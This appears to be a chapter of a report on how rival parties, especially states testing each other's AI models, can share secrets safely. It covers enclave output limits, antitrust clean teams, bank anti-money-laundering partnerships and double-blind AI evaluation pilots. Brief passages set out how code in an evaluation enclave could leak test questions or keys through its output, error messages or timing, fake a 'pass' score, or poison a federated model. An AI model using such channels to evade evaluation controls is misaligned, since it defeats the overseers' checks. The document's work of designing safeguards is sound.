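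Sometimes the reviewer is not allowed to read any of the code because it is a trade secret. The algorithm's owner can show a redacted version, as in some tests of AI models, but the reviewer then has to infer from the visible parts what the hidden parts could do.

Even simple code can have unsafe output. Fortanix's Amazon example is meant to return four facts about the patient records: the number of entries (8,376), the number of different conditions (129), the most common condition (viral sinusitis) and how often it appears (1,248 times). But the program sends out everything the analysis prints, including error messages. Fortanix notes that it did this for simplicity, and the patients are artificial. With real patients, someone could write an analysis that prints a record, or one that deliberately crashes and includes the record in the error message. DataSHIELD's developers check their error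 messages for this reason.

A leak can also look like a legitimate result, such as an accuracy score with a date of birth hidden in its last digits. *Sharing without Showing* (2024), which describes a system for analysing people's data in enclaves, leaves users to verify that the approved function does not leak. It suggests that future tools could measure how much information a computation can reveal. If a report has a fixed size, anyone can calculate an upper limit on that amount without reading the program.

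### How much a short report can carry

Suppose a report contains 20 figures with four digits each, or 80 digits in total. There are 10⁸⁰ possible reports, so the report can carry at most

log₂(10⁸⁰) = 80 × log₂(10) ≈ 266 bits,

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The program may encode its message in any way it likes, but it cannot send more different messages than there are different reports.

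Picking out one person from the world's population of about 8.3 billion takes 33 bits, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The report could therefore identify eight people. It could do more damage if the recipient already had a list of the hospital's patients, because it could then reveal one yes-or-no fact about each of 265 people, such as whether they have HIV.

The limit falls quickly as the report gets simpler:

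| What leaves | Possible reports | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| 20 passes or fails | about 1 million | 20 bits |
| 20 two-digit figures | 10⁴⁰ | 133 bits |
| 20 four-digit figures | 10⁸⁰ | 266 bits |

A trained model is far larger. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that findings should leave a secure environment but that a "multi-gigabyte blob which may include patient data" should not. medConfidential campaigns for medical privacy, so its caution is unsurprising, but the difference in size supports it. A two-gigabyte file holds 16 billion bits, as much as 60 million of these reports.

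The owner of a large AI model can take reassurance from the same arithmetic. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits. A thief who could smuggle out 266 bits in each report would need about 480 million reports to copy it, and about 60 billion to copy a model with a trillion parameters.

State B's test questions have much less protection. If they are multiple choice with four options, each correct answer takes two bits, so one report could contain 132 correct answers. Short secrets about the model, such as its number of layers, would also fit easily.

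The most dangerous short secret is an encryption key. Fortanix's example uses a 256-bit key, which fits in a single report with ten bits to spare. If state B had copied the encrypted file containing A's model, one report containing the key would let B decrypt the whole file. In the Amazon example, the program that reads the data also handles the key. A safer design would use a separate program to decrypt the model and erase the key before any of B's code started.

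The calculation covers only the report's contents, but the time it arrives can carry information too. A program written to finish at a chosen second within an hour can convey almost 12 more bits. The parties could prevent this by fixing the report's length and release time, and by replacing all error messages with the same single word.

### Repeated runs

Each report can carry 266 bits, so 100 runs can release about 26,600 bits, enough to name some 800 people or give the answers to more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions. DataSHIELD limited individual answers but not the number of requests, and Huth and colleagues needed only a few hundred small answers to recover 250 people's data. Two states would have to agree on a total for the whole series of tests. A total of 1,000 bits, for example, would allow three reports of 20 four-digit figures or 50 reports of 20 pass-or-fail results.

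Rerunning a program on unchanged data reveals nothing new if the program involves no randomness, so it helps to keep the data fixed. TPP rebuilds OpenSAFELY's database every week, so the same approved program could give slightly different answers from one week to the next, and the difference might reveal information about the few patients who had joined or left. DataSHIELD's developers recommend working from a fixed copy of the data.

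An output limit cannot show that a score is genuine. A program that always prints "pass" reveals nothing about the questions and satisfies any limit on the size of the report, and only someone who examines the code would notice that it never runs the test. Code approval still needs an output limit, because without one a single trick that the reviewers miss can leak the whole database. States that could not read all of each other's code would need a particularly small report, and they would still need to read the code that calculates the score.

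## Antitrust clean teams

When two competing companies plan to merge, each needs information about the other that competition law does not let their managers share freely. They usually handle this with people rather than a program. A clean team is a small, walled-off group that is allowed to study the rival's sensitive information for its own side and pass on conclusions that the lawyers consider safe.

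### Why rivals need each other's prices

Suppose a packaging company wants to buy a competitor with sales of £100 million and a profit of £10 million. If £40 million of those sales come from contracts about to expire, and the customers could buy the same boxes elsewhere for 10% less, the profit may soon fall by £4 million. The buyer cannot value the competitor without knowing the contract terms. It also needs to know the competitor's costs to estimate what the merger would save.

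But the two companies are still bidding against each other for customers. Suppose the buyer planned to offer a supermarket boxes at 46p each, then learns that the other company charges 50p. It can raise its offer to 49p and still win, which costs the supermarket an extra 3p a box. If the merger falls through, the buyer's managers still know the other company's price.

Merging companies can break the law by exchanging competitively sensitive information, even if the merger itself is harmless. In guidance from 2018, FTC staff describe two merging hair transplant companies whose chief executives repeatedly told each other about future products, price floors and discounts. The agency did not challenge the merger, but it brought a case over the conversations.

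### The law before closing

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies to merging companies until the deal closes. Its European counterpart, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also covers informal coordination without an agreement. Exchanging prices can help prove collusion under section 1, and exchanging future prices can itself infringe Article 101.

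Large mergers also need time for official review. Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies have to notify the authorities and stay independent during a waiting period. Article 4(1) of the EU Merger Regulation requires notification, and Article 7(1) forbids companies to carry out a merger before the European Commission has cleared it (the standstill duty). According to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the EU's General Court treats these as separate duties, so the Commission can fine a company twice for the same deal.

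Gun-jumping is a breach of the waiting period or the standstill duty. Usually the buyer has started to run the other company too early, but receiving that company's confidential information can be part of the offence.

### A typical agreement

Companies involved in British takeovers published several clean team agreements in 2026. Intertek's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) is between the product testing and certification company and EQT, an investment firm that was considering a bid for it. Tinicum's *Clean Team Agreement* (2026) was drawn up for a possible bid for the engineering company Senior. Its terms are nearly the same, so they are probably fairly standard.

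Each side lists its team's members. People who set prices, sell, market or do research in areas where the companies compete may not join, although the two sides can agree in writing to show them limited information in exceptional cases. New members need the other side's consent, which Intertek and EQT assume if there is no reply within 12 hours. Twelve hours may be enough to check a banker's job title, but a state would want much longer to investigate a scientist on a rival state's team.

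Members may use the information only to assess and plan the deal. Before sharing anything based on it outside the team, they must send a draft to their own side's outside competition lawyers, who decide what to remove. Intertek therefore depends on EQT's lawyers to censor reports to EQT. The agreement also recognises that the lawyers cannot make some information safe to share, and that information must stay within the team.

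Lawyers can make figures safer by removing customers' names, combining the figures or using older ones. Management might read that the competitor's prices were about 5% above their own company's last year, without seeing any single contract. But an average can still reveal an individual price. Suppose a report gives 50p a box as the average price paid by three supermarkets, and the buyer's sales director knows from lost bids that two of them pay 46p and 48p. The three prices must add up to 150p, so the third supermarket pays 56p. FTC staff tell companies to consider whether bidders could piece documents together in this way.

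Some agreements keep the buyer's employees out altogether. Advanced Medical Solutions' *Regulatory Clean Team Agreement* (2026) covers information that the American adhesives company H.B. Fuller needed for advice on regulatory approval of a possible bid. Only outside lawyers, economists and other experts may see the most sensitive material. Lawyers normally have to tell a client anything relevant they know, so H.B. Fuller gives up its right to ask for this material. The lawyers may still use it to give advice, as long as the advice does not let the company "deduce or calculate" the confidential information.

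Two named lawyers at Ashurst check all the advice before H.B. Fuller receives it. The advisers also send written promises to the Takeover Panel, which regulates British takeovers, and must tell the Panel if information reaches anyone outside the team. Ashurst's list names 12 team members but also includes unnamed junior and support staff "as necessary".

If the deal fails, Intertek and EQT have 10 working days to return or destroy each other's information. They may keep copies in automatic back-ups and anything the law or their existing record-keeping policies require them to keep. FTC staff recommend that companies also make bidders destroy their own analyses of the data, since a spreadsheet built from a rival's prices can reveal as much as the price list.

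### Omnicare v. UnitedHealth

In 2005 the US health insurers UnitedHealth and PacifiCare were discussing a merger while each prepared to offer Medicare Part D, a new government-subsidised drug plan for older and disabled people. Both were negotiating with Omnicare, a pharmacy company that supplied nursing homes. UnitedHealth agreed to pay Omnicare 12% less than the published wholesale price of each drug, plus a fee. PacifiCare got a 16% discount, in a contract Omnicare signed two weeks before the merger closed.

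After the merger, UnitedHealth told Omnicare that it was moving to PacifiCare's cheaper contract. Omnicare sued under section 1, alleging that the insurers had used their merger talks to coordinate their negotiations with it.

The appeals court's opinion, *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (Tinder, 2011), describes how the insurers exchanged information. UnitedHealth wanted to know how PacifiCare's drug plan affected the company's value. An actuary who worked for a UnitedHealth affiliate met PacifiCare's representatives, who told him their projected average bids. He gave them UnitedHealth's equivalent figures in a sealed envelope addressed to a PacifiCare executive who was not at the meeting. He then wrote a report on the risks and withdrew from further work on Part D.

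PacifiCare's outside lawyer cut the parts of the report he thought were competitively sensitive. UnitedHealth's outside lawyer reviewed the rest and sent it to a handful of executives. That group did not include the person who, according to Omnicare, oversaw UnitedHealth's drug contracts for Part D. The report was vague. One conclusion, for instance, was that PacifiCare appeared to have priced differences in benefits appropriately, but the prices were not included.

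The court ruled for the insurers in January 2011. Robins Kaplan, a law firm that had defended UnitedHealth, quotes the court's description of the exchange as "generalized and averaged high-level pricing data, policed by outside counsel". The lawyers' review therefore counted in the insurers' favour. It was stricter than the review in Intertek's agreement because a lawyer for the side giving the information edited the report first.

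The ruling is still a limited endorsement. The court found that Omnicare had not met its burden of producing evidence that pointed towards a conspiracy and away from independent decisions. The judges also accepted that companies could use sham merger talks as cover for a cartel. The insurers had exchanged at least one specific figure, when PacifiCare told UnitedHealth in June 2005 that it expected a 16% discount from pharmacies.

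### Altice and PT Portugal

The telecoms group Altice agreed in December 2014 to buy the Portuguese operator PT Portugal. The contract gave Altice vetoes over parts of PT Portugal's business before the European Commission had cleared the deal. Cuatrecasas' *The General Court of the European Union upholds the fine* (2021) reports that the mere possibility of exercising decisive influence over a company, meaning the power to determine its commercial strategy, may be enough to count as gun-jumping. Altice had also used its influence on some occasions.

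The Commission fined Altice €124.5 million in 2018, half for failing to notify the deal in time and half for breaching the standstill duty. The General Court reduced the total by €6.22 million in 2021 (Competition Policy International, *EU Court Upholds Altice Gun Jumping Fine*). In November 2023, the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission could impose both fines, but it cut the one for late notification by another €3.1 million (Engel, Kuhn and Liu, *Gun-Jumping in M&A*, 2023). That left Altice with about €115 million to pay.

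Altice had received detailed information about PT Portugal, which made its position worse, according to a law firm's article on JD Supra. A clean team could have helped with the information sharing, but it would not have made the vetoes lawful.

### XCL, Verdun and EP Energy

The US case shows more directly what can happen without a clean team. In July 2021 the oil company Verdun agreed to buy EP Energy, a competitor in Texas, for about $1.4 billion. Verdun's sister company XCL, which competed with EP in Utah, was to take over EP's wells there. The Department of Justice's complaint in *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025) alleges that the buyers took control of much of EP's business as soon as they signed. XCL halted EP's new drilling for several weeks, and EP needed the buyers' permission to spend more than $250,000.

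EP had put confidential documents in a virtual data room, a secure website where buyers examine a company before a sale. Two days after signing, a Verdun sales and marketing employee used information from it to suggest changes to EP's prices. Verdun thought the prices in some of EP's contracts were too low and told EP to raise them at the next negotiation, and EP did. EP also sent the buyers' sales and operations staff daily reports on its production and customers. According to the complaint, none of the companies tried to limit who saw this information or how they used it.

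The violation lasted 94 days. In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5.68 million without admitting wrongdoing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses Record Gun Jumping Penalty Secured by FTC* (2025) called this a record US gun-jumping penalty. The penalty was about 0.4% of the purchase price, which seems a weak deterrent, although the companies also had to sell EP's Utah business to get the merger approved.

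The proposed judgment sets rules for the companies' future deals over ten years. They may exchange sensitive information for due diligence or to plan a merger, but only if competition lawyers supervise the exchange and a non-disclosure agreement covers it. Employees directly responsible for pricing, marketing or selling a competing product may not see the information, and the recipient must delete or destroy it if the deal fails. These are largely the terms of an ordinary clean team agreement, and they would have kept the Verdun employee from seeing the prices in the data room.

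### What people remember

Clean team agreements restrict the work that members do afterwards as well as what they may disclose, because members can't forget what they have read. Even an honest employee who knows a rival's lowest price would find it hard to choose a bid as if they didn't. An enclave's operator, by contrast, can shut it down and destroy the copies inside.

If EQT's bid failed, then for 12 months after talks ended, neither side could give a clean team member a job involving pricing, sales, marketing or research in the areas where the two sides compete. For someone who left the team earlier, the 12 months would start when they last had access to the information. Senior's agreement has the same rule. The actuary in the Omnicare case similarly withdrew from work on Part D.

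The restriction binds the companies, so a member who resigned could still take a sales job at a third competitor. They would still have to keep the information secret under a signed agreement, but the competitor might benefit from what they knew even if they never disclosed any figures. A wider ban on later jobs could itself raise competition problems. BCLP's *Bugged by Non-Competes* reports that in April 2026 the FTC ordered the pest-control company Rollins to stop enforcing agreements that kept more than 18,000 employees from working for competitors, in many cases for two years.

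Ifrah Law's *FTC's Scrutiny of Non-Compete Agreements Provides Key Lessons for Businesses* quotes a test that two FTC commissioners set out in that case. Under it, such a ban is unlawful if it harms competition more than it helps, not counting any benefits the employer could have got through much milder restrictions. A one-year limit on a few people who had seen a rival's prices would probably pass more easily than Rollins's policy, but the case did not involve a clean team.

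A one-year cooling-off period works because commercial information goes out of date. The obligations in Advanced Medical Solutions' agreement lapse two years after the parties' original confidentiality agreement if the talks fail. Some secrets in a test between states might go out of date as quickly, such as the training methods behind a model that its developer will soon replace. But no cooling-off period would be long enough for State B's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, which could still be harmful decades later.

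A state would also struggle to check that its rival was following the restriction. In the Omnicare case, the parties produced millions of pages of documents and nearly sixty witnesses gave sworn testimony, which helped the court establish who had received the actuary's report. The complaint against XCL quotes the companies' e-mails. State B could not demand staff records from state A's AI laboratories to find out where a former clean team member was working.

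### What human judgement adds

A clean team can answer questions that nobody could write a program for in advance. For example, a buyer may need to know whether a competitor's largest contract is likely to survive a merger, which depends on the contract's wording, its price and the customer's other options. An experienced team can read the contract, notice an unusual clause and ask for another document.

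People are also better at considering what the recipient already knows. A rule that every average must cover at least three customers would have allowed the supermarket figure, even though the sales director could use it to calculate the third price. A lawyer who knew about the lost bids would have blocked the figure. The "deduce or calculate" standard relies on this judgement, much as principles-based checking does in research data centres.

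In an AI evaluation between states, a clean team could investigate odd results. If a model refused a question about a pathogen because the question was badly translated, a scoring program might record the refusal as a safe answer, but a team member reading the exchange would see that the test hadn't worked.

But this flexibility makes leaks harder to limit. Fixing the size of a report limits how much information it can reveal, but a conversation has no such limit. An adviser who tells a client to bid no more than £900 million reveals something about the confidential accounts, and a dishonest adviser could reveal more by agreeing on a code with the client beforehand. Outside lawyers who leak secrets risk losing their licence and other clients, whereas a government scientist who passed secrets to their own government might be rewarded.

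Two states could limit the risk by letting an enclave score the test and calling in a clean team only for disputed answers. The team would see only a few of the questions, and could report its decision on each as "count" or "discard". Its members would still remember those questions, so state B would have to treat the questions as known to state A and replace them before the next test.

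## Rival banks working together against financial crime

Banks that share information about money laundering and fraud may have to do so for years while still competing for customers, whereas a clean team has to work only until a merger closes or falls through. The banks have good reason to share, because criminals spread payments over several banks and each bank sees only part of the scheme. *Project Aurora Phase 2*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, puts the money laundered each year at $2–5 trillion, of which authorities seize about 1%.

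### What three banks can see together

Suppose company A runs a café and pays drug money into its bank as if customers had spent it there. On Monday A sends €48,000 to company B, at a second bank, for kitchen equipment. On Tuesday B sends €47,000 to company C, at a third bank, for consulting. On Wednesday C lends A €46,000. Each bank sees its own customer make one payment and receive another, both for amounts a small business might handle. Anyone who could see all three payments would notice that the money went in a circle, and that A could now pass off €46,000 of drug money as a loan.

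To find the circle, the banks would have to combine records they normally keep from one another. They owe their customers confidentiality, and a rival could use a list of profitable business customers to poach them. They also have to keep their suspicions confidential. A bank that has reported a customer to the authorities generally may not let the customer find out, and an honest café could lose its account at every bank in town if a mistaken suspicion spread.

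Banks hide their detection methods too. If launderers learned that a bank looks for money that leaves an account within 24 hours of arriving, they would wait longer. Banks hide these methods mainly from criminals, whereas state B would hide its tests from the state it was working with.

### Swift's experiment with 13 banks

Swift is a cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 banks and other institutions. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes its experiment with federated learning, in which each bank uses its own records, including labels for past frauds, to train Swift's model for spotting unusual payments. The resulting changes to the model go to a server that Swift manages inside an enclave.

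A further step, secure aggregation, prevents the server from learning which bank contributed what. Suppose three banks want to change one number in the model by +4, −1 and +3. The first two banks agree on a random number, 50, which the first adds to its figure and the second subtracts from its own. The second and third do the same with 20. The server receives 54, −31 and −17, which hide each bank's figure but add up to the correct total, 6.

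Secure aggregation also makes sabotage harder to trace. A participant could send changes that train the model to ignore a certain kind of fraud, and the server would receive only a masked number. A bank has little reason to do this because it would weaken its own protection, but a rival state might have a good reason.

In September 2025, Swift (2025) announced results from trials with 13 institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo. A model trained on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. In another trial, the banks used privacy-enhancing technologies to check intelligence on suspicious accounts with one another in real time.

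The announcement gives no detection rates, so "twice as effective" could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It also doesn't give the number of false alarms, which matters because a model can catch more fraud by flagging more payments. The artificial data contained only the frauds its creators thought to include. Swift planned to recruit more banks and then run a second phase on real transactions, which would be a much better test of the model and the banks' willingness to take part.

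Swift already had a fraud service that worked on real payments. It announced a pilot to improve the service with AI, using past patterns on its network and customers' own live traffic (Swift, 2024), and launched the improved version in 2025. Swift already carries the payment messages, so the banks did not need a new way to share data with their rivals, which probably made the improved service easier to put into use than the federated model.

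### Project Aurora and a government prize

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) ran Project Aurora to test how much more money laundering banks could find together than alone. According to the BIS, its Nordic innovation centre finished the first phase in 2023. The team generated artificial payments for more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries and planted laundering schemes among them. It trained machine-learning models to recognise the schemes and used privacy-enhancing technologies to analyse the data while they remained encrypted.

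Finextra's *BIS explores use of data tech and collaboration to combat money laundering* describes how the team compared what the models could find using records from one bank, a whole country and several countries. The team also compared pooling the data in one place, leaving them with the banks, and a mixture of the two. The BIS reports that working together detected three times as much laundering and reduced false positives, meaning honest customers flagged as suspicious, by up to 80%.

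These figures depend on how many of the team's planted schemes crossed several banks, because a joint view adds little when a scheme stays within one. Real launderers do use several banks, so it is believable that a joint view would catch more of them, but the result doesn't show that convictions would triple. The BIS says more work is needed and has started a second phase on the practical obstacles to real-world use.

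The UK and US governments also used artificial payments in a prize competition that ended in 2023. In one part, teams used federated learning to detect suspicious payments, combining artificial transactions supplied by Swift with artificial account records divided among several banks. Other teams then attacked the leading entries to see whether they leaked private information. This tested secrecy more rigorously than a demonstration by a system's own designers would, although the prize did not oblige any bank to use the winning system.

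### Tracing money under encryption in Australia

AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, has a partnership with banks and law enforcement called the Fintel Alliance. In the alliance's alerting project, AUSTRAC wanted to follow money through several banks without telling them whom it suspected. The project's main algorithm, FinTracer, uses a form of homomorphic encryption that lets banks add encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

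In the café example, AUSTRAC could give every account an encrypted number, 1 for A and 0 for everyone else. The encryption is random enough that no two encrypted numbers look alike, so the banks cannot tell which account has the 1. Because A has paid B, A's bank sends A's encrypted number to B's bank, which adds it to B's. In the next round, B's bank sends B's new number to C's bank, which adds it to C's. Only AUSTRAC has the key. When it decrypts C's number and gets a result other than zero, it knows that a chain of payments leads from A to C. The banks don't learn that A was a suspect or that C was a match.

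A chain of payments is weak evidence of a crime, since the first sender probably also paid an electricity supplier, which in turn paid thousands of employees. Investigators have to narrow the search by amount, date or destination. FinTracer's developers reported timings suggesting it could run on a whole country's accounts, but the timings don't measure how many launderers it would catch. It is unclear how much AUSTRAC relies on it in live investigations.

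The encryption hides AUSTRAC's suspicions from the banks and each bank's customer records from the other banks, but AUSTRAC can read the answers. This arrangement suits Australian banks because the law already requires them to report suspicious matters to AUSTRAC. Two rival states would have to find somebody they both trusted with the decryption key, or split the key so that neither could decrypt an answer alone.

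### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

Dutch banks went further and pooled data on real payments. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020 (Siegers, *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands*, 2024). TMNL searched the banks' combined transactions for suspicious connections. It replaced customers' identities with codes and monitored only business customers, according to Privacy-Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*.

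ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* lists TMNL's supporters as the central bank, the finance and justice ministries, the financial investigators and the country's financial intelligence unit (FIU), which receives banks' reports. But TMNL lacked a firm legal basis. In December 2019 the government had begun consulting on a bill that would let banks exchange details of all transactions and hand their monitoring to a joint organisation. The banks went ahead without waiting for parliament to pass it.

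The bill was unpopular because it covered almost everyone. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, called the plan massive and unprecedented. In an internal note published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, officials doubted that members would accept monitoring all customers as necessary or proportionate. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, one member cited the privacy regulator's warning about mass surveillance.

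A new EU anti-money-laundering regulation added to TMNL's problems. In early 2024, Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire* relayed a newspaper report that the banks' method did not comply with the regulation. The finance minister proposed dropping joint monitoring from the Dutch bill. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*, existing Dutch law did not allow joint monitoring either, so the banks would have to wait until the EU rules applied in 2027.

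The banks abandoned TMNL's model in July 2024. O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, reports that they judged it incompatible with the regulation. The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024) presents the decision as a redesign, but also says that TMNL would halt its existing activities. A year later, the consultancy Projective Group, in its *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025), counted TMNL among the initiatives that had failed.

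TMNL is the best evidence here that competing banks will pool real payment data and can keep doing so for several years. It is poor evidence of how well pooling works. When the banks announced the change, they spoke of the approach's substantial potential, which is less informative than the number of launderers caught would be.

### What Article 75 will allow

Article 75 of the EU regulation permits "partnerships for information sharing". Anti-money-laundering rules apply to many kinds of firm besides banks, and any of these firms may join, as may public authorities. Officiële Bekendmakingen's *verschillen en overeenkomsten bepaling over gezamenlijke transactiemonitoring uit het AML-pakket*, an official Dutch document, compares it with the abandoned bill:

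| | Dutch bill | Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Banks in the Netherlands | Firms across the EU with anti-money-laundering duties, and public authorities |
| Whose data | All customers, except private individuals' transactions under €100 | Higher-risk customers, and those about whom a firm needs more information to judge the risk |
| What they may share | Transactions, but not reports of unusual ones | Transactions, customers' identities, owners and suspicions |
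| Check before starting | None by the supervisor | The supervisor verifies the safeguards |

The partners can therefore share more information about fewer people. The European Union's article *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024) also requires firms to record every exchange. They may share information produced by AI only if people have adequately overseen the process, and information about a reported suspicion only if the FIU that received the report agrees. A bank may not close an account based on another bank's information without making its own assessment. Supervisors can require an independent audit of the partnership.

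The limit to higher-risk customers makes it harder to find circles like the one in the example, because none of the three companies looks risky to its own bank. The risk appears only when someone combines the payments. A's bank might argue that it needs more information to judge A. If regulators accept that argument for every customer with an unexplained payment, they will come close to the general monitoring that the Dutch parliament disliked. If they apply the limit strictly, banks will find a circle only after one of them has become suspicious.

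Encryption might solve this problem by letting banks compare all their payments and reveal only the suspicious circles. But Article 75 does not specify whether such a comparison would count as sharing information about everyone whose payments went into it. It requires security measures, including ones that let firms replace names with codes, as TMNL already did.

Firms may have to wait for an answer. AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, says that Article 75 will apply from 10 July 2027. AMLA is writing guidelines with the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, and plans to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027. Firms could therefore have very little time between the final guidelines and the start date.

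Some banks are already experimenting within the old rules. In Tweede Kamer's *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (2025), two Dutch ministers describe a pilot in which several European FIUs and banks exchange information about specific cases. They expected its first results in 2026. Because the pilot starts from known cases, it will test how well the partners cooperate more than whether they can find schemes that nobody suspects.

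### Singapore's COSMIC

Singapore's parliament amended its financial services legislation in 2023, before the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, opened a platform called COSMIC in April 2024. Six large banks took part at first: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. The platform initially covered the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation.

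A bank may use COSMIC only when a customer shows enough warning signs. It can ask another bank for information about the customer, volunteer information to a bank that may be affected, or place an alert on the platform for all participants. The more a bank wants to disclose, the stronger the warning signs must be. The statute protects banks from civil liability if they share information in good faith and with reasonable care. Banks must keep the information they receive confidential and should hear a customer's explanation before ending the relationship.

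In the café example, A's bank might notice that the café was depositing more cash than a café its size could plausibly take in. It could then ask the other two banks about B and C, and together they would probably find the circle. If nobody became suspicious of the cash, COSMIC would not reveal anything. TMNL's pooled records could in principle have exposed the circle without any prior suspicion, but that would have meant examining many honest businesses too.

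The banks on COSMIC exchange readable information about selected customers rather than computing with data they can't see. MAS runs the platform and can see what they share. The arrangement works because all six banks already answer to MAS, which can inspect and penalise them. States A and B have no such regulator above them.

### Whether law matters more than technology

Deloitte lists trust, incentives and senior leadership as conditions for sharing information about financial crime, and suggests that confidence in the legal basis may matter most. Deloitte has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells advice on regulation, but the two live schemes support it. TMNL had real data, five committed banks and the central bank's backing, but it stopped because of the law. COSMIC uses much simpler sharing technology and had a statutory basis from the start.

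Two cases cannot settle the question, especially since they differ in more than their legal basis. The Dutch bill covered nearly every customer in the country, whereas COSMIC covers only those who arouse suspicion. Dutch politicians might have been more willing to accept a system that kept ordinary payments encrypted throughout, but they never voted on one. The experiments by Swift and the BIS provide little evidence either way, because their customers were artificial and had no privacy for the law to protect.

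The United States shows that banks need legal permission to share data and clear guidance on what it covers. American banks have had a simple legal gateway for sharing for decades, according to Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75*, and Mondaq's *Central bank remarks on combatting financial crime* calls the European version narrower. Yet in June 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime unit still had to spell out what banks may share to stop scams. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, welcomed the clarification but wanted Congress to put the protection for sharing into law.

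Even with clear permission, banks would need common definitions of fraud. PYMNTS's *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (2026) argues that the US payments industry has plenty of fraud data but does not agree on what the data mean. One bank might record a fraud whenever a customer loses money to a scam, and another only when a thief breaks into the account. A model trained on both banks' data would learn from inconsistent labels, however well the encryption worked. X9, a financial standards body, has set up a forum to work on common definitions. Two states would similarly have to agree on what counts as a dangerous answer from an AI model before they compared evaluation scores.

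Incentives can also push banks towards sharing too much. ING and ABN AMRO paid settlements of hundreds of millions of euros in 2018 and 2021 for failing to prevent money laundering, and the central bank was strict with the whole industry. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (2026), a report by the Dutch national auditor, the Algemene Rekenkamer, found that banks' reports of unusual transactions rose from almost 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024. The banks whose supervision it examined had about 13,000 full-time staff working against money laundering in 2024, but there was little evidence of what these efforts had achieved.

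The auditor also found signs of discrimination. Mosques and migrant churches had far more trouble with banks' checks than Catholic and Protestant churches did. A joint system could pass one bank's prejudice on to the others, which is a good reason for Article 75 to require each bank to make its own assessment. But a bank may not make that assessment carefully if it fears a fine for missing a launderer and faces no penalty for turning away an honest customer.

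The claim therefore holds reasonably well for launching a project with real customers, since the law can stop even a scheme the banks want. It is less certain that law keeps a project going, because COSMIC is still young. The banks have a lasting reason to cooperate, since they all face fines for missing launderers and losses from fraud. But State A might lose interest in a joint test after the first bad score, and no legislature could order it to continue.

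## Double-blind evaluation of a proprietary AI model

Hospitals and drug companies were already testing hidden algorithms on hidden records when OpenMined, a US non-profit, set out to do the same with AI language models. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the model and the model owner never sees the test questions. OpenMined took part in a rehearsal with public material in 2024 and in the first such test of a proprietary language model in 2026.

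OpenMined develops PySyft, free software for analysing data that belong to someone else. As OpenMined describes it, analysts send their code to the data's owner for review and get back only the results. OpenSAFELY works in much the same way for patient records. A double-blind test is harder to arrange because two owners must approve every program.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined's partners in 2024 were staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, in place of one of its own, and that the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of a secret test.

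Each organisation put its asset on its own PySyft server, along with a mock version, an invented substitute in the same format. The enclave was a third computer, on Microsoft's cloud, with an NVIDIA H100 chip. A researcher at either organisation could write a test program using the mock versions and submit it with rules on which assets it would use and who would get the result. Both organisations then read and approved the program. Their servers sent the real assets to the enclave, the program ran, and only the researcher who had started it received the result.

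This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the program and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the program. The total excludes the time each organisation needed to get internal permission to take part. The team had meant to assess that delay but published no figure for it.

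The pilot fell short of a real test in several ways. Whoever wrote the test program could see the model's whole architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a commercial model. GPT-2 was small enough to run in one enclave, but a large model needs many chips, and the timing of messages between them might reveal something about the model. Participants also found the security checks too technical and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed its central goal because neither organisation had trusted the enclave with a real secret.

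### Google's model and two sets of secret prompts

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google had let outsiders run double-blind evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, evaluated the model first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

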